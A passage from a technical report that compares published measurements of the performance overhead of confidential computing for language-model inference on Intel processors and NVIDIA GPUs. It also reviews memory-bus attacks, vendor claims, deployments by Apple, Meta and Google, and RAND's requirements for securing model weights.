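Such a design is hard to build into a GPU, because a GPU runs whatever program the customer supplies and cannot distinguish weights from other data. The software would have to declare how it uses each region of memory, and a wrong declaration could open a security hole. This requirement would be hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's promise that existing programs will run unchanged in confidential mode. The problem would be smaller on a chip built only for neural networks.

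Outside researchers also have trouble testing their ideas on real GPUs. Gu and colleagues note that the designers of Graviton, an early research proposal for a GPU with its own TEE, could evaluate it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. They add that researchers generally have more freedom to modify other kinds of accelerator. Very low overheads for full memory protection are plausible, but no one appears to have measured them on a commercial AI accelerator.

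### What encrypted memory costs on ordinary processors

Server processors already encrypt their memory, and small models can run on them without any accelerator. Chrapek and colleagues measured the performance of Llama2 7B, an older Meta model, on Intel Xeon processors. Intel provided the hardware and some other support. They ran the model in four settings: directly on the hardware, in an ordinary virtual machine, in a confidential virtual machine under TDX, and under SGX, an Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The ranges below cover both throughput and time per token.

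| Setting | Compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | No virtual machine | 1.8–5.4% |
| SGX | No virtual machine | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX | No virtual machine | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX | Ordinary virtual machine | 3.0–7.0% |
| TDX across two processors | No virtual machine | 12.1–23.8% |

The 3% to 7% overhead that TDX adds to an ordinary virtual machine is the closest figure for the overhead of memory encryption, but it probably includes other sources of overhead. Processors track memory in pages, and TDX can't use the largest page size, 1 GB. In tests with two processors, this restriction alone added 3.2% to 5.2% overhead to an ordinary virtual machine.

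Chrapek and colleagues also timed each part of the model. TDX added the most time to the attention calculation and one of the large multiplications. Both move a lot of data, so they conclude that memory encryption is a major cause. The inference is reasonable, but small pages also slow down work that moves a lot of data, and the timings can't separate the two effects.

The overhead shrank when the processor had more arithmetic to do for each byte it read. With 16-bit numbers, it fell from 7–10% to 4–7% as the batch grew, with a low of 2% at a batch size of 64. It also fell as prompts grew to about 2,048 tokens, then rose again because the KV cache had outgrown the processor's own fast memory. An accelerator with encrypted HBM would probably behave the same way and lose the most performance with small batches or very long conversations.

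Using two processors caused much larger losses because the link between them encrypts everything that crosses it, and because neither TDX nor SGX reliably places data next to the processor that uses it. Chrapek and colleagues report overheads of up to 230% for SGX, which must refer to added time, since throughput cannot fall by more than 100%. Another memory setting, which divides one processor into several zones, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42% until they switched it off, so poor data placement can add much more overhead than encryption.

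For small jobs, a confidential processor can be cheaper than a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at rental prices, generating tokens cost up to twice as much on an H100 as on a processor when handling one request at a time. At a batch size of 128, the costs were equal. Longer prompts eliminated the processor's advantage at smaller batch sizes. In a test with four requests, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage. Large models are also too slow on processors. With Llama2 70B spread over two processors, the confidential server took longer than 200 milliseconds per token, the limit the study uses because people read at about that pace. Processor-only inference is therefore an option for a small model with light traffic, such as an internal tool at a hospital, but not for a large public service.

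### Replay protection and attacks on the memory bus

None of these figures includes full replay protection, because current server processors don't have it. Early versions of Intel's SGX used a tree of counters, but only for a small protected area, whereas a confidential virtual machine can have hundreds of gigabytes of memory. For 512 GB, 8-byte counters would fill 64 GB, and many reads would need several more reads to check them. Intel and AMD chose to preserve speed and capacity, so their processors encrypt memory without a counter for each block and rely on access checks to stop the hypervisor from putting back old data. Asad and Grunseid describe TDX as detecting replay, which is true of attacks by software but not of attacks by a device attached to the memory.

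In 2025, researchers showed that the second kind of attack is practical. According to a press report, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, three attacks that year exploited physical access to a server. The latest, TEE.fail, which the report describes as cheap and simple, used a small piece of hardware between a memory module and its slot to defeat the current protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. More generally, encryption without counters gives limited protection against someone who can watch or alter the traffic to memory, because repeated data remain recognisable and old data remain valid.

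NVIDIA's position on such attacks is ambiguous. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential mode aims to protect against devices inserted on the PCIe and DDR memory buses, and hosts use DDR memory. But they do not say where basic physical attacks end and the excluded, sophisticated ones begin. Using a cheap device in a memory slot seems to count as a basic attack, which NVIDIA promises to stop, although the host's memory is Intel's or AMD's responsibility.

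Encrypting HBM would not have helped. Prompts and answers pass through the host's memory, as do the keys for the link to the GPU. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. The host's memory is therefore a more urgent problem than HBM for most customers.

Fixing it may also reduce performance less. The 21% estimate applies to decode limited by memory bandwidth, but on a GPU server the limit is the bandwidth of HBM, not of host memory. Slower host memory should therefore slow a GPU server much less than it would slow a server that runs the model on its processor. The main risk is that the scheduler would slow down and leave the GPU waiting between steps. Nobody can measure this until a processor manufacturer offers replay protection for large memories again.

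## How large are the reported slowdowns, and why do they differ?

In published tests of language-model serving, the overhead of confidential mode ranged from zero to 59%. Groups that ran the same model on the same type of GPU have reported overheads that differ by more than a factor of four. Most of the variation comes from how busy the server was, how long each decode step took and which version of the serving software the testers used.

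### The published results

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) also tested three models on an H100 and an H200 in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that attests individual programs inside a confidential virtual machine. They also measured the overhead of confidential mode.

In the table, "seller" means a company that sells confidential computing: Phala (Zhu and colleagues, Yin and Wang), Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid) or Tinfoil (Verma and Drean). Each overhead is the throughput lost as a share of the ordinary server's throughput. Figures originally reported on another base have been converted.

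| Measured by | Interest | GPU | Model | Software | Load | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Nov 2024 | Seller | H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 request | 6.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Nov 2024 | Seller | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 request | 8.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | University, Intel support | H100 | Llama2 7B | vLLM 0.8.5 | Several batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
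| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | Seller, borrowed hardware | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | vLLM | 1.19 requests/s | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | Seller, borrowed hardware | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM | Mostly 128 requests | 13–26% |
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | Seller, borrowed hardware | B300 | Two mixture-of-experts models | vLLM | Not stated | 25–28% |
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | Seller, borrowed hardware | B300 | GLM-4.7-Flash, speculative decoding | Not stated | 1 request upwards | 23–59% |
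| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | Seller, borrowed hardware | H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM 0.22.1 | Not stated | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Seller | B200 | Qwen3-8B | SGLang as released | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Seller | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Patched SGLang | 1–32 requests | 0–6.5% |
| Verma and Drean, June 2026 | Seller | B300 | Gemma 4 31B | vLLM 0.22.0 | 8 requests | 11–22% |
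| Verma and Drean, June 2026 | Seller | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6 | vLLM 0.21.0 | 1–128 requests | 32–57% |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | Makes the GPUs | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B | Patched SGLang | 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | Mozilla subsidiary | H100 | Mistral-7B | Not named | 10 requests/s | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | Mozilla subsidiary | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not named | 5 requests/s | 17.5% |
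| Schambach and colleagues, 2026 | University, a seller and a cloud company | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | TensorRT-LLM 0.17.0 | Batches of 1–64 | about 26–39% |

The last row is an inference, because Schambach and colleagues report throughput overheads of 35.0% to 62.8% without naming the base. A server that lost 35.0% of its throughput would take 54% longer per token, but they found that the interval between tokens grew by only 35.2% at the low end. The figures are consistent if the overheads are percentages of confidential throughput, which puts the loss at about 26% to 39%. They also describe their platform's overhead as negligible. This is true of what the platform adds to a server already in confidential mode, but a reader could easily mistake it for the overhead of the mode itself.

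The abstract of Yin and Wang's paper gives the loss in serving throughput as 13% to 27%. The range excludes GLM-4.7-Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the second of which lost 36% to 41%.

### Spare capacity hides the loss

The 1.1% result comes from a B300 that received 1.19 requests a second, each needing about 1,000 tokens. When requests arrive more slowly than a server can process them, throughput depends on how fast they arrive. The confidential server kept up, so it produced almost as many tokens as the ordinary one. The test doesn't show how many more requests either server could have handled.

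Wang and colleagues also sent requests at a fixed rate, but far faster than their server could process them. The ordinary server generated each Mistral-7B answer at 28.5 tokens per second for about 35 seconds, so an answer had roughly 1,000 tokens. To keep up with ten requests per second, the server needed to generate about 10,000 tokens per second, but it produced 1,459. Users would have waited an average of 280 seconds for the first token.

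Their 15.0% is therefore a fair measure of lost capacity. Their other headline result for this model, a 21.8% increase in time to first token, mostly reflects queue length and is a poor measure of prefill time.

Both kinds of result are useful to an operator. A company with enough servers for its busiest hour will notice little loss of throughput at night, when half of them are idle. But the loss of capacity matters when it decides how many servers to buy, because it has to buy enough for the busiest hour.

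### Short steps lose the largest share

Confidential mode adds a partly fixed delay to each decode step, so anything that lengthens the step lowers the percentage. Several groups saw this on software that nobody had adapted to the mode:

- More requests: Schambach and colleagues' loss fell from about 39% to 26% as the batch grew from 1 to 64. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, Zhu and colleagues lost 6.8% with a single request and 3.2% at full load.
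- Longer prompts: with eight requests in progress, Verma and Drean lost 22% of Gemma 4 31B's throughput on 128-token prompts and 11% on 8,192-token prompts. The answers were longer too.
- Larger models: Verma and Drean lost 8% with Llama 3.1 8B on a single H200 and 1% with Llama 3.3 70B.

Zhu and colleagues also report almost no overhead for a 70-billion-parameter model on the H100, but this understates the overhead in commercial use. They compressed the model with a general-purpose 4-bit format to fit it on one GPU, and it produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. On the same GPU, confidential mode added 0.6 milliseconds per token to the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.7 milliseconds to a 14-billion-parameter model. A delay of that size would be negligible in a 400-millisecond step. A commercial service would run the large model many times faster, so the same delay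 would be a larger share of the time per token.

Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite about size, because Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more performance than Mistral-7B. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It needs more memory than Mistral-7B but less arithmetic per token, so its larger loss fits the general pattern.

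The same reasoning explains most of the extra loss in mixture-of-experts models. Yin and Wang attribute this loss to expert routing, which they say adds small exchanges between host and accelerator to every step, but their throughput figures support the simpler explanation. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how much longer the confidential server took to produce 1,000 tokens.

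| Model on one B300 | Type | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Overhead | Time added per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Dense | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14.2% | 70 ms |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Mixture of experts | 5,583 | 4,040 | 27.6% | 68 ms |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Dense | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13.0% | 45 ms |
| Qwen3.6-27B, steady state | Dense | 5,070 | 3,729 | 26.4% | 71 ms |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 5,282 | 3,981 | 24.7% | 62 ms |

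The two Gemma models lost nearly the same amount of time per token. The mixture-of-experts version lost twice the percentage because it normally runs more than twice as fast. The Qwen models are harder to compare because the dense one appears twice. Yin and Wang explain its 13.0% as an average over a whole benchmark, including start-up, and its 26.4% as the loss once the server was running steadily. Compared with the steady run, the mixture-of-experts model lost slightly less time. Routing may still add something, but these figures don't show it. (Yin and Wang do not state the load for every row, so the times per token are only roughly comparable.)

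On patched servers with several GPUs, a heavier load can increase the overhead. In NVIDIA's tests with 1,024-token prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% with 4 requests to 7.5% with 128. Asad and Grunseid also saw overhead rise with load when running MiniMax-M2.7. The patches remove most of the fixed delay between host and accelerator. The remaining overhead comes largely from traffic between GPUs, which grows with the number of requests. Verma and Drean's advice to batch aggressively therefore suits unadapted software better than a patched multi-GPU server.

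### The version matters more than the program

Three groups measured the slowdown for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. Zhu et al. and Verma and Drean each found 8% to 9%, while Schambach et al., who used TensorRT-LLM, found up to about 39%. When Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B with TensorRT-LLM on a newer GPU, the slowdown was only about 1%.

The reported slowdowns probably differ because Schambach and colleagues used version 0.17.0, from a server package released in January 2025, while Verma and Drean used a 1.3.0 pre-release that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode. Schambach and colleagues also stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, which shortens each step and increases the percentage lost. A buyer who reads that a program is "optimised for confidential computing" should therefore ask which version introduced the optimisation.

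Ordinary software has also improved, which makes confidential mode look worse. On Hopper GPUs, the studies from 2024 and 2025 found losses of up to 9%, but Yin and Wang's and Wang and colleagues' 2026 studies found 11% to 17.5%. The GPUs had not changed. Yin and Wang's test on an H200 suggests what did:

| Scheduling in vLLM on one H200 | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
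| One step at a time | 3,174 | 3,133 | 1.3% |
| Overlapped steps | 3,497 | 3,106 | 11.2% |

Overlapping one step with the next made the ordinary server 10% faster but did not speed up the confidential one. If the older versions of vLLM did not yet overlap steps, this alone would account for much of the increase in the reported slowdown. The confidential server had not become slower in absolute terms, but it will miss other improvements that depend on overlap unless developers adapt them.

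### Does the penalty grow with faster hardware?

Yin and Wang argue that faster GPUs slow down more. Their main evidence is that the same workload lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The claim is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

Yin and Wang call the software on both cards "the same vLLM stack", although the versions differed. They don't give the throughput behind the 10%, and it is unclear whether that figure covers a whole benchmark or only steady running. If it covers a whole benchmark, the matching figure for the B300 is 13%, and most of the difference disappears.

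Their test of moving KV caches is better evidence for a fixed delay. Confidential mode added about 490 milliseconds to the time to first token on the slower card and 530 on the faster one. The percentage increase was 43% on the slower card and 131% on the faster one, mainly because the faster card took less time to do the rest of the work.

The B300's higher speed explains only part of why it slows down more than the H200. On Qwen3.6-27B with overlapped steps, confidential mode reduced throughput by 11.2% on the H200, a Hopper GPU, and by 21.5% on the B300, a Blackwell GPU. Without confidential mode, the B300 was 29% faster. If confidential mode had added the same time per token on both GPUs, the B300 would have lost 14%. Instead, it added 36 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens on the H200 and 61 on the B300. The B300's higher speed therefore explains about three of the ten percentage points between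 them, and the rest comes from confidential mode adding more time on Blackwell. Verma and Drean's finding that launches slow down more on Blackwell than on Hopper is consistent with this. The calculation assumes that Yin and Wang put the same load on both GPUs, which they imply but do not state for the H200.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, confidential mode slowed the H200 more than the H100 with all three models. The H200's speed can't explain the larger loss with Llama-3.1-8B, because both GPUs ran that model at 132 to 133 tokens per second without confidential mode. The two GPUs were in different machines, and differences between the hosts may have caused the larger loss.

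Two groups agree that Blackwell loses about twice as much throughput as Hopper on busy servers running unadapted vLLM. Verma and Drean report slowdowns of about 14% for Hopper and 25% to 30% for Blackwell. If these are increases in time per token, like most of their figures, they correspond to throughput losses of 12% and 20% to 23%. Yin and Wang report losses of 11% for Hopper and 21% to 26% for Blackwell with Qwen3.6-27B in steady operation.

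New generations will not necessarily lose more performance. Adapted software reduces the B300's loss to single digits, lower than that of many Hopper servers running ordinary software. Part of Blackwell's disadvantage also comes from design choices that NVIDIA might not repeat, such as keeping the NVLink switches outside the trusted area.

### NVIDIA's "up to 98%"

In its post on the B300, NVIDIA describes performance with confidential mode as "nearly identical (up to 98%)" to performance without it. The post also contains the detailed results. These are the throughput losses for 1,024-token answers:

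| Requests in progress | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 results reach 98% of normal throughput. The results range from 92.5% to 99.0%, with a median of 96.5%. The headline figure is below the best result, but "typically 96% to 97%" would have been a more accurate summary and still a favorable one.

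The details NVIDIA leaves out matter more than the difference between 98% and 96.5%. It lists time to first token among the quantities it measured and says the table includes it, but publishes no figures for it. It does not say how many GPUs shared the model, how it divided the model among them, or how often it repeated each run. As mentioned earlier, the ordinary server also ran without the symmetric-memory option.

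The results are still plausible, because Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 0% to 5% for long answers on a different model and GPU, using much the same patches.

### What a token costs in confidential mode

The cost of a token depends on throughput:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second).

Suppose a B300 costs $4 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured for Qwen3.6-27B, a million tokens would cost $0.25 on the ordinary server and $0.31 on the confidential server with vLLM's default settings. Changing the scheduling option would bring the confidential price down to $0.27. If the overhead is *o*, the cost per token rises by 1/(1 − *o*) − 1:

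| Case | Overhead | Increase in cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's best result | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| NVIDIA's worst result | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B on a B300, one step at a time | 9.2% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B on an H100 | 15.0% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B on a B300, default settings | 21.5% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, one request | 54% | 117% |

Wang and colleagues' figures of 17.7% and 21.1% are shares of confidential throughput, so they give this increase directly. To cover it, the researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on similar H100 servers. That would probably be too much for a patched Blackwell server and too little for an unpatched one.

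These figures assume that operators can let each user wait longer, but many can't. For example, a company might promise an average of no more than 25 milliseconds between tokens. With 128 requests in progress, Yin and Wang's ordinary server met that limit, averaging 23.6 milliseconds, but their confidential server averaged 31.1. The company would have to put fewer requests on each confidential server, which would reduce throughput further. None of these groups reports throughput at a fixed latency limit, so the increase in cost for services with strict limits is unknown.

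Confidential mode can also add to electricity costs by raising the energy used per token. Asad and Grunseid say the mode does not affect energy use, because a GPU draws less power while it waits, but this is true per hour and not always per token. On unpatched SGLang with 64 requests, their GPU used 0.062 joules per token with the mode off (687 watts at 11,137 tokens per second) and 0.080 with it on (543 watts at 6,805), an increase of 29%. On Nemotron, where the mode reduced throughput only a little, the difference was under 3% in either direction.

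Attestation adds almost no running time because it happens only at start-up. Schambach and colleagues timed it 100 times for a confidential virtual machine with an H200, and it took 1.16 seconds on average. They ran the verifier on the same host and skipped some checks because their processor was a pre-production model, so a full check over a network would take somewhat longer.

Chrapek and colleagues are the only group to use real rental prices, but they compare confidential CPUs with confidential GPUs rather than GPUs with confidential mode on and off. They used discounted spot prices from Google Cloud, although they measured the GPU on Microsoft's Azure. A provider can withdraw spot machines at short notice, so a public service would normally pay more. The comparison is a reasonable guide for batch jobs on small models but a poor one for a chat service.

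### How far to trust the measurements

Nearly everyone who has published these figures has a stake in them. NVIDIA sells the GPUs and wants the overhead to look small. Companies that sell confidential computing also want it to look practical, but they gain from showing that ordinary software performs badly and that they can fix it, so they have a reason to choose a bad "before" and a good "after". Asad and Grunseid's contrast between 34–39% and under 1% is an example, since the first figure comes from a small model and the second from a large one. But Verma and Drean published losses above 50% for a service their own company sells, which is some evidence of their candour.

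Some of the sources are also not independent of each other. Hang Yin of Phala co-wrote both the 2024 Hopper study and the 2026 Blackwell one. Asad and Grunseid used NVIDIA's patches, as did NVIDIA itself, so their agreement shows that the patches work on two kinds of server, not that two teams found the same solution separately.

Chrapek and colleagues are the closest to independent testers, although Intel supported them. Their GPU test compared a confidential rented Azure machine with an ordinary one of a different type, so other differences between the machines may have affected the result. Wang and colleagues also have no obvious product to sell, but they don't name their serving program, which the evidence above suggests can affect the slowdown more than the GPU does. They also report only averages and medians, which don't show how slow the slowest requests were.

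Many of the figures come from a single run. Verma and Drean generally ran each serving test once per mode, and so did Yin and Wang on the B300. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main MiniMax result five times per mode but took most of their other MiniMax measurements only once. Wang and colleagues averaged three trials in the tests that kept a fixed number of requests in progress.

A single run can be badly wrong. Asad and Grunseid's early reading of 16% fell to 2% after a reboot. That error of 14 percentage points is nearly twice the largest loss in NVIDIA's table. Before the reboot, the GPU showed full utilization and drew more power while producing less. This pattern is a useful warning sign for other testers, because a GPU waiting for a confidential host normally draws less power. No other group describes rebooting before every run, though Yin and Wang started fresh virtual machines for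 one series.

Some reported figures also contain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues report 1.67 seconds between tokens for a model that they also say produced 123 tokens per second. Their throughput figures are consistent with one another, so the error is probably in the unit or the definition of the interval.

Some findings are still solid, because groups with different hardware, models and motives reached them. Unadapted software on a busy server loses roughly 10% to 17% of its performance on Hopper and 20% or more on Blackwell. Such software slows down proportionally more when its steps are shorter. With current patches, a Blackwell server loses less than 10% in most serving tests, though only companies with a stake in the result have measured this. Differences of one or two percentage points between studies are not meaningful, and neither are comparisons between hardware generations that also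 change the software.

### What an independent test would need

The tester should have no product to sell and should pay for the hardware. They should repeat each comparison at least five times on one physical server, with the two modes in alternating order and a reboot before every run. Publishing every run would let readers see the spread.

The ordinary server should run with its own best settings, including overlapped steps and fast exchanges between GPUs, because those are what a buyer would give up. The tester should run both the released and patched software and state the exact versions. Comparing generations would require running the same model on an H200, an RTX Pro 6000 and a B300, using the same version of the same serving program. If the driver allows it, a third setup with a confidential virtual machine but an ordinary GPU would separate the processor's share of the overhead from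 the GPU's.

Load should range from a single request to well past the server's capacity. The most useful result for a company would be the number of requests a server can handle while keeping both waits below a stated limit for 99% of users.

Limited access to hardware is a practical obstacle. Supermicro lent Yin and Wang a B300 server, and they had to return it before they could repeat their best result.

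## Who runs inference in confidential mode today?

NVIDIA has built a confidential mode into its data-centre GPUs since the H100, so many companies own GPUs that could run in this mode but never do. Some cloud companies rent out machines with the mode switched on, and a few companies use it for one feature of a product. The most extensive use would be for an AI developer to run its main service for ordinary customers inside a TEE.

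As of October 2026, customers can rent confidential GPUs, and Apple, Meta and Google process some consumer requests in TEEs. No leading developer appears to have said that its main service, such as ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app, runs in confidential mode. The table classifies each case by its operator's public statements.

| Service | Extent of adoption | What it protects | Slowdown stated |
|---|---|---|---|
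| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | The most demanding requests of one product | Users' requests and answers | None |
| Meta's Private Processing | Some features of WhatsApp | Users' messages | None |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Some assistant features | Users' data | None |
| Confidential GPU machines at Azure and Google Cloud | Cloud product | Whatever the customer runs | NVIDIA claims up to 98% of normal speed |
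| Gemini on Blackwell GPUs for enterprises | Cloud product | Prompts, fine-tuning data and weights | None |
| Google's TPU 8tx | Announced cloud product | Prompts and weights | "Near-zero" |
| Tinfoil | The whole service | Users' prompts and answers | 32–57% for one large model on unpatched software |

### Apple's move to confidential GPUs

In 2024, Apple promised in *Private Cloud Compute* that nobody except the user could read personal data sent to its AI servers, which ran on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the system's extension to Google's data centres, where NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use. The Next Web describes three tiers: simple requests stay on the device, harder ones go to Apple's own servers, and the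 rebuilt Siri uses a model on Blackwell GPUs at Google. Nobody has published the share of requests that reaches the GPUs.

Apple seems to have moved towards confidential mode for speed. According to MacRumors (2026), Apple tried a modified version of Google's Gemini on its own servers, which use Mac chips, and found it too slow. AppleInsider calls it unusably slow. Both outlets rely on The Information, so they are a single source, and Apple has not given this reason itself. If the reporting is right, the problem was Apple's hardware, not encryption.

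Benchmarks compare the same GPU with confidential mode on and off, but Apple could not have turned it off in another company's data centre without breaking its privacy promise. Its alternatives were its own slower servers or a smaller model, and a GPU that loses a fifth of its throughput can still be better than either.

The slowdown Apple accepted is unknown, but the model's size gives a clue. The Next Web puts the model at 1.2 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill seven B200s, so in practice the model would need a full eight-GPU server and send a lot of traffic over encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 0% to 14% with a smaller model on a patched eight-GPU server.

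Confidential mode was only part of the work. Apple says it does not rely on the technology alone to stop attackers who have privileged access outside the confidential virtual machine. It therefore counts all the software, from the firmware up, among the parts that outsiders must be able to inspect. It also keeps:

- a tamper-evident ledger of every Google server in the fleet
- at least two roots of trust from different vendors for the components that could leak user data
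- the encryption keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input

Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies also built an open-source host stack so that outsiders could check the system. Few companies could afford all this. Even Apple launched without the full set of protections, which it said would arrive gradually over a summer preview period.

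### Private features at Google and Meta

Private AI Compute is Google's counterpart to Apple's system. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes it as a platform that runs Gemini models in a hardware-isolated environment and keeps each user's data hidden from everyone else, including Google. Until now it has erased all context at the end of each task. Google plans to add a lasting memory in encrypted storage, with the keys only on users' devices. For each request that needs the memory, a TEE would decrypt the memory, process the request, save anything new and encrypt the memory again. Google has published an independent audit, but the announcement gives no figure for the delay these steps would add.

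Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in 2025, runs on the company's own accelerators, called TPUs. It is unclear whether those chips have their own confidential mode. AMD describes the later TPU 8tx as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. This suggests the earlier TPUs depend on the machine around them for isolation, although "cloud" may refer only to systems that customers can rent. Private AI Compute is therefore good evidence that Google will pay for private processing, but weak evidence about the performance overhead of a confidential accelerator.

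Meta announced Private Processing in 2025 for optional AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. It combines confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, and sending them to an ordinary AI server would have given up that protection. Like Apple, Meta probably had to choose between running the features on slower servers and leaving them out.

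None of the three companies sells a non-confidential version of the same feature, so there is no price to compare. The operator makes up for the slowdown by running more accelerators.

### Machines and services for rent

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed confidential products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but wrote that these provide only some of the guarantees a confidential inference system needs. Protecting the host does not automatically protect an accelerator. Microsoft's Azure rents out H100s in confidential mode, and Chrapek and colleagues used one for their tests. TechRadar reports in *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* that Google also offers cloud customers confidential GPUs.

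Customers get confidential mode on new chips late. Chrapek and colleagues could not rent a confidential B100 in 2025, but by June 2026 Google was running Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode for Apple. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the work "will benefit all Google Cloud customers", but they give no date or price.

The hourly price determines whether the cloud company or the customer bears the cost of the slowdown. If the rate is the same in both modes, the customer gets less output for the same money, and any surcharge for the confidential host adds to the bill. Google's and NVIDIA's announcements don't compare the two rates, and neither do the published benchmarks. A buyer therefore has to compare current prices for the same GPU in the same region, then measure throughput on their own workload.

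Smaller companies go further and run everything in confidential mode. Tinfoil, for which Verma and Drean write, is one. They mostly serve models whose weights anyone can download, so they need to protect only prompts and answers. They also tend to charge by the token, so they, not their customers, lose money when a server slows down. The best public evidence of what privacy is worth to customers would be a careful comparison of these companies' prices with those of ordinary hosts of the same models, but nobody seems to have published one.

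Customers who buy confidential inference may have no faster option. GitLab's coding assistant, for example, can now use models from Privatemode, a provider that runs them on confidential hardware. The intended customers are companies whose compliance teams forbid them to send source code to an outside AI service. The sellers argue that without confidential mode, these companies would have to buy their own GPUs or do without the assistant. The sellers have an interest in this argument, but it fits what Apple and Meta did.

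### Google's confidential TPU

The TPU 8tx, which pairs an existing Google accelerator with AMD host processors, could make confidential inference available on hardware other than NVIDIA GPUs. TechRadar notes that Google chose AMD over its own Axion processor, probably because its existing confidential virtual machines run only on AMD and Intel hardware.

AMD says the host verifies the accelerator's identity and configuration "before granting it direct access to protected memory". The TDISP standard is designed for this. If Google and AMD have implemented it in full, the TPU 8tx would not need the bounce buffer, and Google's claim of a near-zero penalty would be plausible for traffic between host and accelerator.

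There is no independent measurement of the TPU 8tx, and it is unclear what baseline Google used for its claim, because TechRadar reports the claim in the same sentence as a comparison with the TPU 8t, which has a slower network. Customers may also have to wait, since Google's documentation still says, according to TechRadar, that TPUs cannot be attached to confidential virtual machines.

The protection seems to resemble NVIDIA's. AMD says prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in host memory and on the way to the accelerator, and promises "hardware isolation" while the accelerator works on them. The wording suggests that the TPU's HBM holds unencrypted data behind access controls.

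### What RAND asks for

User privacy explains most of the deployments so far. The case for protecting weights rests largely on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024) that draws on interviews with about thirty experts. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with the qualification "when available" and three conditions:

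1. The TEE must resist physical attacks.
2. A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, must encrypt the weights.
3. The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have checked in advance, and that code may output nothing except the model's answers.

RAND wrote in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet the first condition. Blackwell has not clearly changed that, as the TEE.fail attack showed.

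RAND's second condition is hard for a large service to meet. Hundreds of servers need the same weights, so they normally get the decryption key from a shared key service. A literal reading of the condition rules this out, because the key exists outside the TEE that uses it. A key service that itself runs in a TEE, like Apple's, would come closer to meeting it.

SL5 requires more than any current accelerator provides. RAND wants a version of the hardware security module, a tamper-proof device that banks and certificate authorities use to store and use secret keys without ever releasing them. RAND's version would hold the entire model, run inference and limited fine-tuning, and have no function that outputs the weights. RAND expected every production service at SL5 to use such devices but knew of none in existence. RAND also wants the computing time to be independent of the weights, so that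 an attacker cannot learn about them by timing the answers.

RAND's experts agreed unusually closely that confidential computing was a strategic next step and feasible in the near term, though "not production-ready" in mid-2024. They disagreed more about cost, which RAND discusses mainly as lost productivity, convenience and efficiency. RAND says the measures with the largest effects on productivity and culture were the most controversial.

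Another SL4 measure could reduce throughput far more than confidential mode. RAND proposes that hardware limit the total data leaving a protected installation to a small share of the size of the weights each year, and gives 5% as an example. For a model of 1 TB, that allows

50 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 KB per second.

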